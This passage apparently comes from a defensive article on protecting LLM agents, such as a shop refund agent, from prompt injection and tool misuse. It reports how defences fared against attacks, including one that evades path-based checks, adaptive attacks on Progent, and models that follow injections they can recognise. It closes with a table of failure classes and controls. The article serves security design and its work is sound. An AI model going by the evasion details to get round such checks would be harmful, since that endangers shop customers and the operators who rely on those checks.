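| Checks on tools, such as permitted lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
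| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The result for tool checks is a warning for the shop, which relies on several of them. The checks that failed matched the form of an action, and an attacker could get the same effect with a different form. For example, a rule that blocks one file path fails if the same data is available at another path. A key that can refund only Priya's order doesn't have this weakness.

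Requiring a simulated user to confirm the agent's actions lowered task completion. With one model, GPT-5.6-luna, the agent finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence. The agent finished most tasks when the defence tracked data instead.

Rules outside the model seem to hold up fairly well against attackers who adapt, but the tests are still weak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an adapted attack on Progent, the system of per-call rules. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper cautions that one simple attack on one weak model proves little. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. When ordinary code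 checked each reply, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, though searching a reply for a known secret is much easier than deciding whether a refund is right.

### Reasons to keep a filter

A filter that covers a minority of failures can still be worth having because it costs little. Chen and colleagues' filter costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models they tested.

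A filter also stops many real attempts. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which people attacked an email assistant and could adapt to its defences, filters blocked many attacks that had already made the assistant send an email. Even a filter that eventually fails can slow the attacker down, and each extra attempt is another chance for an alarm to reach someone. Chen and colleagues' attacker needed an average of 17 attempts with the filter and 10 without it, counting each failed attack as 64 attempts.

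Models don't reliably use their ability to recognise attacks, which is another reason for a separate check. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the injection when asked only to classify the page.

Models are also getting better at resisting injection. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve published injection attacks on real products, including EchoLeak, and the five models they tested caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In the 27-model test, the flagship models also attempted the injected action much less often than the cheaper ones. A filter and a resistant model together should stop more attacks than either alone, unless both miss the same ones.

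OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for LLM applications, and a single successful attack can expose a whole customer list. A filter is a reasonable precaution, as long as the agent's permissions don't depend on it.

The base-rate problem matters less if an alarm triggers a response that takes less work than a human review. When the filter flags an order record, the shop's runtime could let the agent keep reading but block refunds and outside emails for the rest of that task. A false alarm would delay one customer's refund, but most summaries and delivery questions would go through as normal.

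### A signal and a control for each class

NIST's request for comments on agent security, in the Federal Register (2026), mentions agents that pursue the wrong objective as well as agents that attackers hijack. Among existing safeguards it lists least privilege, which limits the damage in both cases. Most of the controls below likewise work whether or not anyone has written hostile text:

| Failure class | Best signal | Best control | What can still go wrong |
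|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The call doesn't match the agent's plan or the user's request | A short menu of clearly different tools, with permission to call none | The agent misreads the request, so the plan is wrong too |
| Wrong arguments | A value has no source in the request or the records | Code that looks up or calculates the value and refuses a mismatch | The value comes from the right record but the wrong field |
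| Excessive scope | The agent touches an order, file or account outside the task | A credential that covers only the task and expires with it | The agent does harm within the task's limits |
| Confused deputy | The person asking has no right to the record | A check of that person's authority on every call, and of where important values came from | An employee with broad access asks for something harmful |
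| Resource exhaustion | Calls or spending rise without progress | Limits on calls, tokens, time and money before each call, and idempotency keys that stay the same across retries | An attacker uses up the full allowance in every session |
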